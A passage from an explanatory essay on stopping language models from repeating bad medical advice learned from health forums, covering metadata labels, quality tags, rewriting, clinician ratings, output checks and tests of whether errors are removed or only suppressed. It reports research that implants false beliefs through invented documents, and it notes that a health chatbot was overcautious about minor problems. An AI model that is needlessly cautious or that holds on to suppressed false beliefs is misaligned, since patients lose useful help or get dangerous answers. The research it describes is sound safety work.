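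Labels have also worked in ordinary pretraining. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's site address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

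Random strings worked as well as real addresses, as long as each site kept the same string. The benefit therefore came mainly from showing the model which documents belonged together. The real addresses were useful later for steering the model. On one set of common-sense questions, it got 60.9% right when the questions followed a trivia site's address and 53.6% when they followed 4chan's.

One of the study's ten tests, TruthfulQA, comes fairly close to measuring inherited errors, because its questions invite common misconceptions. The labelled model scored 38.5% and the standard model 35.2%. But a standard model trained on more data scored 37.8%, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the result is weak evidence that labels reduce such errors.

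A developer also can't use site addresses to tell the two replies about bleeding apart, because both have the same address. The developer would have to label each reply, for example with the writer's verified occupation.

Tagging training text by quality could work better than removing harmful text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to score training text, then trained language models to predict the text given its score. Asking these models for high-scoring text reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. The method worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback.

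*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives a later account of the same experiments. Quality tags did better than the other four methods in most comparisons, although filtering produced better code. The paper also cites a follow-up in which tagging only a fraction of the data reduced toxicity, so a developer might need to tag only the threads that mention an alarm symptom.

Labelling faces the same obstacle as filtering because it also needs a scorer that recognises bad medical advice. But the scorer's mistakes should do less damage in labelling. A filter that mistakes a physician's reply for bad advice deletes it, while a wrong label leaves it in the corpus for the model to read.

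### When a label isn't enough

Labels that merely warn of a falsehood may not stop a model from believing it, especially when the falsehood is as plausible as "it's just piles". *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that presented false facts as true, then repeated this with a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning reduced belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

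This seems to conflict with the studies in which models learned to rely more on some tags than others. One possible reason is that the training text in those studies also contained questions and answers that gave evidence of what each tag meant. A warning that appears only on the false documents provides no such evidence.

The wording of the warning may matter too. *gabeorosan s shortform* describes informal fine-tuning experiments in which the warning "The document below is false" had little effect on models' belief in the document. Having a credible expert call it false reduced that belief significantly. If this holds up, the physician's own explanation would be a better label than a moderator's note that the reply is wrong.

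Models also use statements about reliability in a prompt poorly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with four options. Each prompt included a predictor's answer and the probability *p* that the predictor was right. When wrong, the predictor chose at random among the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the prediction should multiply the odds of the predicted answer by *p* / ((1 − *p*)/3). At 25% this factor is 1, so the prediction is worthless, and at 0% the prediction rules the answer out. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer even at 0%. A chatbot that retrieves the thread about the cream might therefore lean towards the thread's advice even if the system labels forum posts as unreliable.

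Labelling can also have drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial languages and found that it made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short excerpt. Someone who types only "Best cream for piles?" gives a model very little text to infer from. The level of detail in the labels matters too. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels sped up learning, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

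### Keeping the correction with the error

Rewriting puts the correction into the text itself, so it doesn't depend on the model learning what a label means. Maini and colleagues used a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, to turn unsafe pages into explanations of the risks, and their safest models were trained partly on reworded pages. The rewritten text came to over 100 billion tokens. Health forum text makes up an estimated 27 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so rewriting all of it would be a smaller job.

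Keeping the whole thread in one document would be easier, but if the reply about the cream directly follows the question, the model learns to give that answer first and the correction second. A chatbot usually gives one answer and stops, so the correction might never appear.

A rewrite could combine the two replies into one answer. The rewriter would also need the question, because the same reassurance would be fine for someone who had noticed a spot of blood once.

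A rewriting model that has learned a false claim could insert it into thousands of threads. That would replace forum members' varied errors with one repeated error, which a model trained on the rewritten text is probably more likely to learn. Clinicians would need to check a sample of the rewritten threads, particularly those that mention alarm symptoms.

### Clinicians' ratings and checks on answers

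After pretraining, a developer can train the model on clinicians' ratings of its answers. The method is the same as with votes, but clinicians can recognise a missed alarm symptom. The developer could also grade answers automatically against criteria like those that clinicians wrote for HealthBench, though only for dangers that someone had foreseen.

Later training on clinicians' ratings addresses omissions directly, while methods that search a corpus for false statements mostly miss them. For example, a clinician can mark down an answer that describes a cream accurately but doesn't mention the need for an examination.

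Clinicians' ratings could also make a model too cautious, since a rater has little reason to penalise advice to see a doctor unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health was already too cautious about minor problems. To prevent this, raters would have to mark down needless referrals as well as missed emergencies.

Another option is to check each answer before the user sees it. Alber and colleagues, who trained models on false vaccine articles, also built such a check. It extracts medical claims from an answer and looks for them in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. This implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was not harmful.

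Like other checks on claims, it would miss "no need to bother a doctor" because the phrase contains nothing to look up. A simpler check could use the question instead, and request a new answer if the user mentions blood in the stool and the answer doesn't recommend an examination. This would catch the most dangerous part of the advice about the cream without judging whether any statement is true, but someone would have to write a rule for each alarm symptom.

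### Removed or only suppressed?

An output check can block an error the model learned from its training data, but it can't remove the error because it leaves the model unchanged. Post-training changes the model, but the error may remain and reappear when a question is worded differently or someone trains the model further.

To test whether post-training corrected an error or only suppressed it, researchers could ask the same question in many neutral ways, including in the style of a forum post. If the wrong answer returned only for the forum-style questions, post-training had probably just suppressed the error, as Dubiński and colleagues found with models trained on insecure code. Questions that assume a false claim are a poor test because a model may simply go along with the premise.

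Testers would need to try many wordings of a question to find such failures. If a model gives the dangerous answer to 2% of wordings, a test with one randomly chosen wording will miss it 98% of the time. A test with 20 independently chosen wordings has about a one in three chance of finding it (1 − 0.98^20).

Further fine-tuning is the other common test. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) reports that the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted retraining more than ten times as well as models that relied on post-training. This is good evidence that leaving a subject out of pretraining lasts longer than teaching a model not to discuss it.

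This is weaker evidence about medical errors, because the filtered models had never learned the subject, whereas a medical chatbot has to know about bleeding. Post-training can teach a model the correct answer in place of the wrong one, which may last better than training it to refuse. Instruction tuning barely helped the models trained on false medical articles, but it may not have included correct answers to those false claims.

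Suppressing harmful advice is good enough for a patient if it works however they ask the question. It is riskier for a hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own letters. That training could weaken the suppression even if every letter is accurate, so the hospital would need to repeat the medical safety tests afterwards, with questions written the way patients write them.
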